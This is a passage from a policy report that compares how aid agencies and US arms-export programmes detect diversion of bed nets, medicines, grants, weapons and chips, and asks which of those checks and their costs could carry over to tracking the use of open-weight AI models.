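One charity had handed out 1,040 nets in six of the villages, and the researchers found 170 of them, or 16.3%, on the beaches. The share ranged from 5.9% to 43.3% by village. These are high rates, but the researchers had chosen fishing villages because people there already used nets in this way, and few people who live far from a lake have fish to dry. Cohen and Dupas, who worked elsewhere in western Kenya, found that over 90% of women still had their nets at home.

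So the striking reports were accurate about the beaches but did not reflect what most recipients did. Conversely, a national average of 5% misuse could hide a village where almost half the nets are on the beach, much as Olken's district figures hid the villages that lost their rice.

Using a bed net for fishing doesn't always leave someone unprotected. Of the 85 owners who answered questions, 78 also had bed nets in use at home. Minakawa and colleagues argue that there probably weren't enough nets for everyone, since an earlier survey had found an average of 2.0 nets and 3.6 people per house. But under the common planning rule of two people per net, the average house had enough. Some houses must have had fewer nets than average, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the owners on the beach lived in them.

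### Why resale may help the recipient

Suppose an agency spends $20 to bring a sack of wheat to a family that already has some grain but no money for a sick child's medicine. The family sells the sack for $12 and buys the medicine. The agency intended the wheat for the family, but the family needed the medicine more. Someone else nearby will probably eat the wheat, and may pay less for it than before. The sale is wasteful mainly because the family got $12 from a gift that cost $20.

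If many recipients sell their rations, the agency may be giving them the wrong thing. Punishing sellers could stop the sales but would leave recipients worse off. Giving cash instead would be better where local shops have enough food. Where they don't, cash may just push up prices, and a sack of wheat is worth more to a family than its cost suggests.

This argument assumes that the recipient chose to sell. But an official might demand half of each ration in return for a place on the list, and that grain would appear in the same market as grain that families sold freely. The argument also assumes that whoever sells the goods acts for the whole household. A donor does not have to respect a father's choice to sell his child's special food to buy beer.

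Resale is harder to justify when the original use also benefits other people. Cohen and Dupas cite a trial in western Kenya in which households within 300 metres of villages with treated nets gained about as much protection as the villages themselves, because the nets reduce the spread of malaria. A family that sells its net gets all the money, while its neighbours share the loss of protection. If the buyer hangs the net over another child's bed, however, the protection only moves to a different house.

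A donor therefore can't judge resale by its frequency alone. If 20% of families sell some wheat to buy milk, the programme may be working well. If officials steal 20% of the wheat before it arrives, the families lose a fifth of their food and get nothing in return. An investigator who only counts sacks in the market could report 20% in both cases.

### Marks on medicines

Medicines are used up when patients take them, so investigators often look for the packets in shops. In 2010, Roger Bate and colleagues reported finding donor-funded antimalarial drugs in private shops in Africa. Patients should have received these drugs free or at a low price from public clinics. A packet labelled for public clinics is good evidence of diversion when it is found in a private shop.

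The share of packets in shops that were diverted from donors differs from the share of donated medicine that is stolen. If shops in a country sell a million packets a year and 20% of these came from donors, then 200,000 packets were diverted. If donors supplied ten million packets in total, that is only 2% of the donated medicine. Donors therefore need delivery records as well as a study of shops to work out how much of their medicine is missing.

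Finding marked goods in shops can also be a sign of success, as it was for the Affordable Medicines Facility for malaria. The programme, which ran trials in several countries from 2010, subsidised antimalarials so that private shops could sell them cheaply. Packets carried a green leaf, which showed customers that the medicine was subsidised and let researchers check how many shops stocked it and at what price. Finding these packets was not a sign of success in countries outside the programme.

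In 2002, investigators discovered that traders were taking HIV drugs that GlaxoSmithKline had sold at a discount for patients in Africa and reselling them in Europe. The following year, the EU banned imports of medicines that manufacturers had registered as discounted for poor countries. These medicines carry a logo so that customs officers can recognise them. The rules apply only if a manufacturer registers its product, and someone still has to open shipments to find the logo. But they made illegal resale easier to prove without requiring anyone to track the drugs through Africa.

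### Money for Ugandan schools

Nobody can recognise donated money in a market, so researchers have to compare the amount sent with the amount received. Reinikka and Svensson (2004) did this for grants from Uganda's government to primary schools, some years before Olken used a similar method for rice. According to Olken, they compared the central government's records with a survey of school officials. They found that schools had received on average about 13% of what they were due between 1991 and 1995. Local officials had kept most of the rest or spent it on other things.

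The government then began to publish the grant amounts in newspapers, so that head teachers and parents could see how much their school should get. By 2001, schools were receiving over 80% of the money. Many people took this as proof that publicity can stop corruption cheaply. Reinikka and Svensson later found that schools closer to a newspaper seller had improved more.

Other economists thought publicity got too much credit. Paul Hubbard pointed out in 2007 that the government had reformed its finances and the grant system in the same years, under pressure from donors who were paying more attention to education. The newspapers may have worked partly because officials already expected someone to check. The Indonesian card study is stronger evidence that information helps, since Banerjee and colleagues could compare villages that got the cards with similar villages that didn't.

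## How well do end-use checks on weapons and controlled exports work?

End-use monitoring means checking who holds a transferred good and what they use it for. A government that exports missiles can refuse to ship them until the buyer agrees in writing how it will use and guard them, and can later send inspectors to count them. The United States has used these checks to keep a fairly good count of its most sensitive weapons, but in wartime the count depends heavily on what the recipient reports. The checks don't measure what share of all exports is diverted.

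### From promise to penalty

Suppose the US government gives an allied army 100 Javelins, which are anti-tank missiles that a soldier can carry. In peacetime, monitoring has five steps:

1. **Undertaking.** The ally agrees to use the missiles only for authorised purposes, to store them securely and not to pass them on without US consent.
2. **Check before shipment.** US officials confirm that the recipient and the planned use are acceptable. For a commercial sale, they may also check that the buyer exists and really placed the order.
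3. **Record.** The US military service that supplies the missiles sends their serial numbers to a central database.
4. **Inspection.** Staff from the US embassy compare the missiles with the database within 90 days of delivery and once a year after that. They also inspect the storage site.
5. **Penalty.** If the ally breaks the agreement, the State Department investigates. It has to tell Congress about substantial violations, which by law should end the assistance.

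Three US departments run checks of this kind.

| Programme | Department | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Sentry | Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) | Weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments |
| Blue Lantern | State | Weapons and military services that companies sell abroad under licence |
| End-use checks | Commerce | Goods with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computer chips |

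The Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) manages Golden Sentry. Embassy staff carry out inspections, and DSCA sends its own teams to check whether both the ally and the embassy are following the rules. According to DSCA's manual, the law requires the programme to provide "reasonable assurance, to the extent practicable" that recipients keep their promises.

Only some weapons go through all five steps. Golden Sentry reserves enhanced monitoring, its closest checks, for 21 types of equipment that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or could do serious damage in the wrong hands. These include Javelins, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and night-vision devices. Most rifles and trucks get only routine monitoring, which is much looser. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Ukraine* (2024) found that equipment under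 routine monitoring made up 91% of the value of the weapons that the United States had approved for Ukraine from its own stocks. The Defense Department generally recorded whether it had delivered this equipment, but not whether Ukraine later lost it.

### How Blue Lantern chooses its cases

The State Department keeps a watch list of about 295,000 people and organisations and compares it with the names on export applications. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, officials reviewed 173,514 matches. They began more than 390 Blue Lantern checks in 82 countries, or about one for every 440 matches, according to a summary of the department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials can make these checks before they grant a licence, before the goods leave or after they arrive.

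The department closed more than 350 cases that year and judged 27% of them, or about 95, unfavourable. It gave these main reasons:

| Reason for an unfavourable result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Someone refused to cooperate | 55 |
| The foreign company was unreliable, or officials had damaging information about it | 29 |
| Officials couldn't confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods | 20 |
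| Officials couldn't confirm that the foreign company existed | 9 |
| The goods had no secure storage | 5 |

The reasons add up to 118, so some cases presumably had more than one. Few of these reasons amount to evidence of diversion. A company that refuses to cooperate may be hiding a resale, or may not want foreign officials in its warehouse. A buyer that doesn't seem to exist is more worrying, because smugglers often use front companies. But if officials discover this before they approve the licence, they can refuse it, so an unfavourable result may mean the check prevented a diversion.

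The share of checks with unfavourable results was over 40% in 2019, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and 30% in 2022, according to the newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. It was more than a third in 2024. The fall to 27% could mean that buyers became more reliable or that officials picked less suspicious cases. The regional figures vary even more. In South and Central Asia, the share rose from 16.7% to 50% in one year, but only about 16 of the new checks were in that region, so a few cases could explain the change.

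### Why the results don't give a diversion rate

Blue Lantern officials look for trouble, so the exports they check are probably riskier than the rest. The overall diversion rate depends on both groups:

D = c × u + (1 − c) × v

Here D is the share of all exports that buyers divert, c is the share that officials check, u is the diversion rate among checked exports, and v is the rate among unchecked exports. The checks provide some information about u but none about v.

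Suppose companies make 10,000 exports, officials check the 400 most suspicious, and 27% of those checks have unfavourable results. Suppose also that every unfavourable result is a real diversion, which is certainly an exaggeration. The checks then find 108 diversions. If there are no others, the overall diversion rate is about 1.1%. If buyers also divert 5% of the 9,600 unchecked exports, there are 480 more diversions and the overall rate is about 5.9%, but officials would still report an unfavourable rate of 27%.

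A department could estimate the overall diversion rate by choosing exports to check at random. If the true rate were 5%, a random sample of 300 would usually give an estimate between about 2.5% and 7.5%. But it would find only about 15 diversions, whereas 300 checks on suspicious exports would find 81 at the assumed rate of 27%. A department that mainly wants to stop bad sales is therefore right to target suspicious exports. It could still use a few dozen checks a year on exports chosen at random, which would at least show whether diversion was a serious problem among the exports it doesn't normally check.

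### Ukraine: a peacetime system in a war

On 12 February 2022, twelve days before Russia's full-scale invasion, the United States ordered most of its officials to leave Ukraine, including the embassy staff who monitored weapons. The amount of equipment to monitor then grew sharply. Between 2016 and 2021, the Defense Department had authority to provide less than $2 billion of security assistance under its two main programmes for Ukraine. By September 2023, the government planned to provide more than $42 billion in weapons and equipment under the same programmes, according to GAO.

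Some monitoring staff returned later in 2022, but security rules kept them out of most areas outside Kyiv. Weapons often reached the front within days of entering the country, and nobody could safely count them there. The State Department also suspended its routine Blue Lantern checks in Ukraine and for a while relied on the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to confirm transactions.

The Defense Department's Inspector General, its independent watchdog, found that by June 2023 Ukraine had received about $1.7 billion worth of weapons under enhanced monitoring, and that inventories were overdue for just over $1 billion worth (*Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles*, 2024). An inventory was overdue if the database showed no count within the first 90 days or within a year of the last one.

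The inspectors also sampled 303 items from the database to see who had counted them. Between February 2022 and March 2023, US staff counted 15 in Ukraine and 47 in a neighbouring country on their way there, and Ukrainian forces counted 73. Nobody counted the remaining 168.

#### Letting the recipient do the counting

In December 2022, DSCA changed its rules for war zones so that US staff would count weapons before delivery when they could, and Ukrainian officers could do later inventories and report the results themselves. The two sides used video calls, emails, text messages and barcode scanners. Ukraine had ten scanners, all at supply depots rather than the front. Ukrainian forces also began sending full inventory reports every three months.

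The share of items with overdue inventories fell quickly, as the Inspector General's two evaluations show:

| Date | Items with overdue inventories |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | 87% |
| 2 June 2023 | 60% |
| 12 July 2023 | 56% |
| 31 May 2024 | 12% |

By May 2024, the value of the overdue items had dropped to about $200 million, although the total value of the weapons under enhanced monitoring had risen to $2.6 billion. Much of this improvement in the records came from Ukraine's own reports. When Ukrainian officers reported that a missile had been fired or destroyed, US staff marked it as inactive and took it off the overdue list, but they seldom had any way to confirm what had happened to it.

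Defense Department officials told GAO's auditors that self-reporting gave them information they couldn't have collected themselves. That is a good reason to use it, since they often had no other information about weapons near the front. But by October 2023, the department had not formally evaluated whether the new rules still ensured that Ukraine used the weapons as agreed.

#### What a missing record means

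An overdue inventory doesn't show that anyone stole or sold the item. If soldiers fired a Javelin in March 2022 and nobody reported its serial number, the database would list it as overdue by that summer and for years afterward. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that 67% of the items still overdue in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022. Of these older items, 91% had never been inventoried there. More than half of those were Javelins, Stingers and other single-use weapons, and Ukraine had not kept track of the serial numbers of the Javelins and Stingers it fired in 2022 and 2023. The inspectors concluded that Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of them.

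Records of losses can also be wrong. Ukrainian forces listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired, but later found them still in stock. These look like honest mistakes, since someone hiding a theft would be unlikely to report finding the missing weapon. But a dishonest officer could exploit the same weakness by selling a missile and reporting that his unit had fired it.

The US didn't properly record some weapons because other countries had supplied them to Ukraine. An ally needs the State Department's consent to give Ukraine its American missiles, but State didn't always tell the Defense staff who had to track them about the transfers. The inspectors found no inventory data for 30% of the items under enhanced monitoring that other countries had sent. Ukraine's own reports sometimes revealed such items, along with night-vision devices that came from US stocks but were missing from the database.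 In a separate 2024 review, GAO recommended that the departments collect delivery information from the other donors.

#### Did anyone divert the weapons?

The Inspector General's first evaluation left this question to criminal investigators. The latest official answer comes from the US military command for Europe. It told the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026), who oversees US support for Ukraine, that the Defense Department had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse up to June 2026.

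The statement doesn't cover weapons that Russian forces captured, because the department classifies capture as a battlefield loss. That is sensible for judging whether Ukraine kept its promises, but anyone assessing whether US technology reached Russia would have to count captured weapons too.

The absence of evidence is also fairly reassuring for missiles that US staff counted in a depot, but much less so for rifles that nobody tracked after delivery. The department may not have recorded every allegation either. In August 2023, DSCA's central list contained one allegation that someone had improperly transferred US weapons to Russian forces since the invasion. Defense officials in Poland told GAO that they knew of others, which they considered consistent with Russian disinformation, but DSCA had never received them. The officials may well have been right, but nobody can review their judgement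 if the allegations aren't on the list.

Missing records can cause political harm even if nobody has stolen anything. Defense One (2024) reported that gaps in the records had helped politicians such as JD Vance, then a senator, argue for an end to military aid, although the Inspector General had found no systematic diversion of important weapons.

Ukraine was an extreme case, but the United States has had similar trouble elsewhere. In November 2024, the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the weapons in Israel that required enhanced monitoring, according to Defense News (2025). Investigators blamed a lack of staff and changed conditions in the country. The war explains only part of the gap, because the figure was 69% before the fighting began.

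### What happens when a government breaks its promise

A promise about how to use weapons is more credible if breaking it has consequences. The State Department decides whether a foreign government has violated an agreement, but relies mainly on the Defense Department to notice possible violations. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations in February 2025. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. For most of the known incidents, it couldn't show that it had determined whether they met the legal test for reporting.

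Some of the 150 incidents may have been trivial, such as a broken fence around a depot, but if State doesn't record its decisions, Congress can't tell whether it dismissed an incident for good reasons or never looked at it. GAO also found that State had not shared its findings with the embassy staff who could have prevented a repeat. A government may be reluctant to accuse an ally whose help it needs, and cutting off weapons in the middle of a war could harm both countries, so the threat of ending assistance is less credible than the wording of the law implies.

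### Commerce Department checks and diverted AI chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security deals mostly with companies, which are easier to punish than allied governments. In the 2025 fiscal year, it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them.

The bureau made only 54 of the checks before deciding on a licence, or roughly one for every 560 of the approximately 30,500 licence applications it processed in the 2025 calendar year. The other 1,786 took place after shipment, when an officer can confirm that the goods have arrived but may be too late to stop the buyer from reselling them. The bureau's summary doesn't include the share of checks with unfavourable results.

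An officer can visit a foreign company only if the government there allows it. China and Russia have both prevented or delayed such visits. In October 2022, the bureau announced that it would put companies on a public list of unverified buyers, and later on a trade blacklist, if their governments kept blocking checks. That December, it blacklisted several Russian companies for this reason. It also removed more than 20 Chinese companies from the unverified list after China let inspectors check them. The threat of losing trade can help inspectors get in, though access alone doesn't show that diversion has fallen.

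The bureau's largest chip case shows how a buyer's stated address can hide where goods are really going. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to illegally send China $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro. One of the accused was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro. According to the indictment, the group sent the servers through front companies in Southeast Asia. A court had not yet ruled on the charges when the bureau published its report.

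If the allegations are true, an officer who checked only the first buyer's paperwork could have approved the sale. Visiting the warehouse would have been a better check, but servers remain useful for years and a buyer can move them the day after an inspection. At a hypothetical $300,000 per server, the alleged $2.5 billion scheme would have involved over 8,000 servers. The bureau's account of the case doesn't mention an end-use check, so the case isn't evidence that such checks catch smugglers. It also doesn't show how much smuggling goes undetected.

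### Can checks deter diversion that they seldom detect?

Supporters of end-use checks can reply that catching offenders is only part of the purpose. A dealer who knows that an inspector might visit may decide not to sell the goods on. In a simple model, the threat works if:

p × F > G

Punishment deters a dealer if its cost to him, multiplied by the chance that the authorities catch him, exceeds his profit from the diversion. If he can make $1 million and has a 1% chance of getting caught, the punishment has to cost him more than $100 million. Few fines are that large, but prison or a ban on all future trade in American goods may frighten him more than a fine. He may also overestimate the chance of an inspection.

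The Bureau of Industry and Security claims that tougher enforcement is restoring "the power of deterrence". As evidence, it reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and indictments from 112 to 162. These figures show that offenders faced more punishment, but not that fewer people broke the rules. More indictments could mean that smuggling increased. A low number of recorded violations would also be ambiguous, because it could result from either successful deterrence or poor detection.

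Better evidence comes from outside the arms trade. Olken, who measured the missing rice in Indonesia, later ran an experiment on village road projects there. He told some villages that government auditors would definitely examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. The promise of an audit reduced the share of money that went missing by about eight percentage points. But these villages knew auditors would come, and they couldn't move or hide a road, whereas most exporters face a small chance that an officer will visit a warehouse. The Commerce Department could test whether its own checks deter anyone by warning a random group of foreign buyers that it will inspect them, then inspecting both that group and a similar one that got no warning.

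## Which of these checks could work for something that can be copied?

An inspector can discover that a missile is missing by counting those left in the depot, but this doesn't work for open-weight models because copying a model leaves the original in place. Some of the checks on aid and exports still have useful counterparts for models, especially when a donor keeps helping a known recipient after handing over the model.

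### How weights differ from wheat and missiles

Donors monitor food aid partly to make sure that it reaches hungry people before someone else takes it. This reason doesn't apply to model weights, because if a clerk copies a ministry's language model, the ministry still has it. Donors may still want to know whether recipients benefit from the model and whether anyone uses it to cause harm.

Copies of a published model have no serial numbers, and making a copy doesn't reduce any stock that could be counted. Olken found missing rice by subtracting what families received from what the warehouse issued. If a hub records 1,000 downloads and people run 5,000 copies, the same subtraction gives minus 4,000, which shows that people made copies but not who has them.

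The developer also can't take a copy back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against publishing the weights of the most capable models, points out that the developer can't limit how often people use a downloaded copy.

| Check on goods | Counterpart for an open-weight model | Main weakness of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Counting stock | None | |
| Custody records, which show who held the goods at each stage | A list of people who registered to download the model | It ends at the first private copy |
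| Recall | A public warning and a corrected version | Users can ignore both |
| Market surveys | Searches of hubs, scans for open servers and usage figures from hosts | They miss models on private computers |
| Marks on sacks and packets | Watermarks and fingerprints | They can fade or fail, and they don't identify the user |
| Recipient surveys | Surveys of organisations that deploy the model | Nobody has a complete list of these organisations |
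| Hotlines | Incident reports | Victims seldom know which model was involved |

Market surveys could be more accurate for hosted models than for goods sold on market stalls, because hosts already have exact counts of requests and would not have to estimate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that hubs could publish regular reports on downloads, and that hosts could do the same for the number of requests or users.

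The simplest mark is the model's own answer to the question "Who are you?" According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers can train a model to reply with its name and version. But a company that sells the model under its own brand can easily change the answer with a system prompt.

Hotlines are much less useful for something that can be copied. A villager who knows how much rice she should get can complain when it doesn't arrive, but nobody loses anything when a model is copied, so nobody reports it. People complain only after someone has used a copy to harm them. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the effects of even low-risk models through whatever feedback channels they have. These channels are most likely to bring in fault reports from ordinary users, who know which model they were running.

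### What a random sample can show

Suppose a researcher could choose deployments of a model at random and examine each one. A deployment here means one person or organisation running the model for some purpose. If a share p of all deployments is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains no harmful ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, the researcher sets this chance to 5%:

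(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Doctors use the same rule for surgical complications that have not yet occurred. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications among more than 30 patients.

The table applies the rule to a hypothetical model with ten million deployments.

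| Deployments examined, all harmless | Upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful deployments that could still exist |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | 100 |

The Malawi Red Cross visited almost 23,000 households for its 2019 bed net survey. Ruling out a harmful share above one in 100,000 would take about 13 times as many visits.

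These are upper limits, not estimates. If a government multiplied the 1% limit by ten million deployments and announced that 100,000 were harmful, it would be treating the worst plausible case as the likely one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and advise combining the sample with everything else known about the risk. Suppose earlier evidence is worth about as much as a random sample of 10,000 deployments with one harmful case. Adding 300 harmless deployments barely lowers the estimate, from one in 10,000 to one in 10,300.

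A sample of 300 is much better for studying common uses. If 60 of the 300 deployments were in education, the true share would probably lie between about 15% and 25%. That is precise enough for a developer to judge whether schools are important users. Teachers also have little reason to hide their use.

The same sample is almost useless for detecting rare and severe harm. If one deployment in 100,000 is harmful, about one in 333 such surveys would include a harmful case. If each harmful deployment caused $1 billion in damage, the average across all deployments would be $10,000. A survey could correctly show that nearly everyone uses the model responsibly and still miss most of the damage.

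The rule also assumes that the researcher recognises every harmful deployment. If they would recognise only a share s, the limit rises to about 3/(n × s). With a one in ten chance of noticing harm, 300 apparently harmless cases rule out only a harmful share above 10%. Refusals to answer are a bigger problem. If 30 of the 300 people refuse, all 30 could be hiding harmful use, and fraudsters are more likely to refuse than schools.

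### Why nobody can draw that sample

Aid agencies can often choose households at random from a register, but there is no register of an open-weight model's users. Hubs, hosts and internet scans each cover only some users, and even their combined lists would miss a person who received the model on a portable drive and runs it offline. An organisation that appeared on several lists under different names would also be more likely to be sampled.

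Each list can still support a conclusion about the people on it. If a host reviewed 300 randomly chosen customers and correctly found no harmful use, it could rule out a harmful share above 1% among its customers. But the result says nothing about anyone else:

Highest possible overall share = q × 3/n + (1 − q)

Here q is the share of all deployments that the list covers. With a list that covers 90% of deployments and 300 harmless cases, the limit is 0.9% + 10%, or 10.9%. Nearly all of it comes from the deployments that the list omits, so examining more customers would hardly lower it. In practice, nobody knows q.

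### When the donor keeps helping

The comparison with aid works best when a donor supplies a model to named institutions and continues to support them. For example, a donor might give a health ministry an open-weight model for 200 clinics, provide computers and staff training, and retrain the model each year on the country's medical guidelines. The donor can't take the model back, but it can withhold the next year's retraining, so the ministry has a reason to send the reports it promised.

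The donor also has a complete list of the 200 clinics. If ten of them never used the model, visits to 60 clinics chosen at random would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of those ten. The visitors could also count the computers by serial number. Computers, money and trainers' time are scarce, like food, so ordinary checks for theft and waste still make sense for them.

Checking whether a nurse had taken home a copy of the original model would be pointless, however, since she could download it anyway. The donor should worry more about a private derivative trained on patients' records, because someone might be able to extract parts of those records from its weights.

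Visitors could ask how often staff use the model, what errors they have noticed and whether patients get better advice. Visitors should not need to read patients' conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate users.

### What existing programmes monitor

Meta gives grants to organisations that use its Llama models for social purposes. Meta (2024) announced $500,000 for Wadhwani AI, which proposed a tool to assess and improve English reading in public schools in Gujarat, India. Meta's *Fostering Innovation and Economic Opportunity* (2025) describes a later recipient that built a chatbot to help people navigate public services.

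Meta's *Llama 3.1 Impact Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2024) require recipients to report each year on how they use the money and how it affects the community. Recipients must also show Meta their receipts and accounts on request. Meta can demand the money back if a recipient breaks the terms or sends a seriously misleading report. Before paying, Meta screens the organisations and may check their identity and bank details.

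These duties are conditions of the grant, so an organisation that downloads the same model without one has none of them. Recipients write the annual reports themselves, and those hoping for another grant have a reason to describe their results favourably. Meta could learn more by visiting some of the projects.

A donor can ask for reports after the money has run out. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms and Conditions* require recipients, if asked, to provide annual reports on intellectual property for five years after the agreement ends. An AI donor could similarly ask for yearly figures on a model's use, though it would have less influence over a recipient that didn't expect further help.

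Germany's FAIR Forward programme has worked with seven countries in Africa and Asia since 2019. *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme helped create 91 open datasets and 51 open models. One partner, Sunbird AI in Uganda, developed a tool that analyses buildings in satellite images to predict energy demand and suggest sites for renewable power. The programme also trained people and advised governments on AI policy.

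Much of FAIR Forward's monitoring measures what it produced and whether people adopted it:

| What the programme measured | Result or target | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of its language datasets | Over 250,000 by May 2026 | How many people downloaded them and what they did with them |
| Organisations that took up its products or services | 105 | How much each organisation used them |
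| Trainees who say the training helped them to use open AI resources locally | An indicator of 3,000 out of 5,000 | Whether others would agree that their work improved |
| People for whom it laid "foundations for participation" | Over 1 billion | How many of them have used a product built on its work |

The 105 organisations are the most useful of these for further monitoring, because someone could visit them. The figure of one billion counts speakers of the languages in the datasets, so it describes people who might benefit rather than people who have. GIZ, the German agency that runs the programme, states that it compiled the report's data without independent verification.

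Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that open resources can be misused, and they list tailored licences, assessments of AI projects and safeguards for marginalised groups as countermeasures. These may prevent some harm, but they don't provide a way to count cases of misuse after people have downloaded a model. The people running a programme meant to encourage reuse may also be reluctant to make users report to them.

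The United States has started a programme to promote American AI abroad, including models, chips and support. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says a package can include an open-weight model if an American-controlled company provides the services needed to deploy, adapt, secure and support it. Applicants must identify any uses and users that may be subject to export controls. Pillsbury's summary mentions no duty to report on use after approval, though export licences could add one. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

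This programme could collect good information. The supporting company would know its customers and hear from them when something broke. A buyer that relied on the company for security updates would also have a reason to answer its questions. But the company's main interest is selling, and it may not want to tell a government that a customer has misused its product.

China has outlined plans for about 5,000 training places through international cooperation centres, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The organisers would have a list of trainees and could later ask a random sample of them which models they use and for what, much as an aid agency surveys households.

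An institution often stands between the developer and the users. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that the head of the Tanzanian government's ICT Commission is working on a national AI model that local start-ups can build from Chinese or American ones. If the commission gave those start-ups computing or advice, it could ask them to report back. The Chinese or American developer might know only the commission, and would then depend on it to pass on what the start-ups reported.

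### When people download a model anonymously

The comparison with aid is weakest for anonymous downloads. The developer didn't choose the recipients, doesn't know where they are, and gives them nothing afterward that it could withhold. By contrast, weapons inspectors start with a buyer who signed an agreement and a depot they can ask to visit.

Registration helps a little. People who download the open Swiss model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) from its official page must agree to an acceptable use policy, and the hosting site records that they did. But the weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets recipients pass them on without making others agree to the policy.

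A developer could also offer users something in return for information, such as early warnings of security flaws for organisations that register and answer a short survey each year. A hospital might accept, because it needs to know when its model is unsafe. Someone who uses the model for fraud probably wouldn't register, so the developer would learn about ordinary uses but couldn't use the survey to estimate misuse.

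## What would monitoring cost, and who could carry it out?

A small team could follow the public traces of open-weight models for about $1 million a year. Adding company data, surveys and investigators might bring the cost to about $9 million. These are rough estimates based on assumed salaries and prices. The evidence from aid is firmer because researchers have measured the costs and results of some kinds of monitoring.

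### Two experiments that measured the cost

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) gives the costs of his experiment with promised audits of village road projects in Indonesia. The experiment covered 608 villages that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with a grant of about $8,800.

Engineers measured theft independently of the auditors by digging samples from the finished roads, estimating what each road had cost, and comparing that with the village's accounts. The share of money missing was 27.7% in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages that expected one.

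Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken also calculated a net benefit of about $245 per village after including the longer life of better roads, the villagers' time and the economic cost of the taxes that paid for the audits.

The auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and few if any cases were strong enough to prosecute. Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending, but this had little effect on theft overall. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools, rather than village officials, handed them out.

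Telephone calls can be much cheaper than audits. In 2018, the Indian state of Telangana set out to give 5.7 million farmers a total of about $0.9 billion in cheques, which local agricultural officers distributed. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the state told a randomly chosen quarter of its 498 officers that a call centre would ask at least 100 of their farmers whether the money had arrived. The centre surveyed 22,127 farmers in two weeks, including some in the comparison areas.

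Bank records showed that 83% of farmers in the comparison areas eventually cashed their cheques. The share was 1.3 percentage points higher where officers expected the calls, so about 8% fewer farmers missed out. The calls in those areas cost about $36,000, or roughly $3.40 for each farmer reached, and led to about $1 million in extra payments, at 3.6 cents per additional dollar delivered. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the economic benefit was about four times the cost.

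The farmers' answers matched the bank records in 88.6% of cases. But when the researchers ranked pairs of officers using each source, the rankings differed 31% of the time. They concluded that the calls could identify officers who needed prompting, but perhaps not those who deserved punishment.

Monitoring open-weight models is unlikely to bring similar returns. In both experiments, the people monitored were identifiable officials with supervisors, and they changed their behaviour because they expected to be checked. In Telangana, the improvement appeared before anyone received the results of the calls. Someone who runs a model anonymously at home does not expect to be checked, so monitoring would have to justify its cost mainly through what others do with the findings.

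### What aid agencies usually spend

Aid agencies often set monitoring budgets as a share of the programme budget. USAID guidance suggested spending 1% to 3% of programme funds on external evaluation, not counting its partners' own monitoring. *Incorporating Atlas in the IGCE*, a guide for USAID staff, gives a range of 4% to 13% for monitoring, evaluation and learning together.

Monitoring costs more in dangerous places. *The Use of Third-Party Monitoring in Insecure Contexts* (SAVE, 2016), from a research programme on aid in war zones, reports that donors who hired outside monitors spent 3% to 5% of their budgets on them. A single visit by an Afghan monitor cost between $2,000 and $4,000. The World Food Programme at one point had 143 outside monitors in Afghanistan for $2.5 million a year, or about $17,500 each. *Seven Requirements for Successful Third Party Monitoring* (Sagmeister, 2015)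 estimates that agencies spent about $200 million a year in total on such monitoring in Afghanistan.

Most agencies in Afghanistan rated the credibility of their outside monitors' data between 5 and 7 out of 10, and almost all had frequently found irregularities, such as reports from places the monitors had never visited. SAVE found that agencies had to set up further checks to "monitor the monitors", and that they had underestimated the time and money this would take.

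A percentage of training cost is a poor guide to the monitoring budget for an open-weight model, because the cost of monitoring depends on how many people use the model and how hard they are to find. At 3%, a developer that spent $100 million on training would have $3 million for monitoring, however widely the model was used. A small, cheap model that runs on an ordinary laptop may be harder to monitor than a large one that most people use through a host.

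### What similar organisations spend

Government AI institutes and organisations that deal with illegal online material provide closer comparisons.

| Organisation | Main work | Yearly spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
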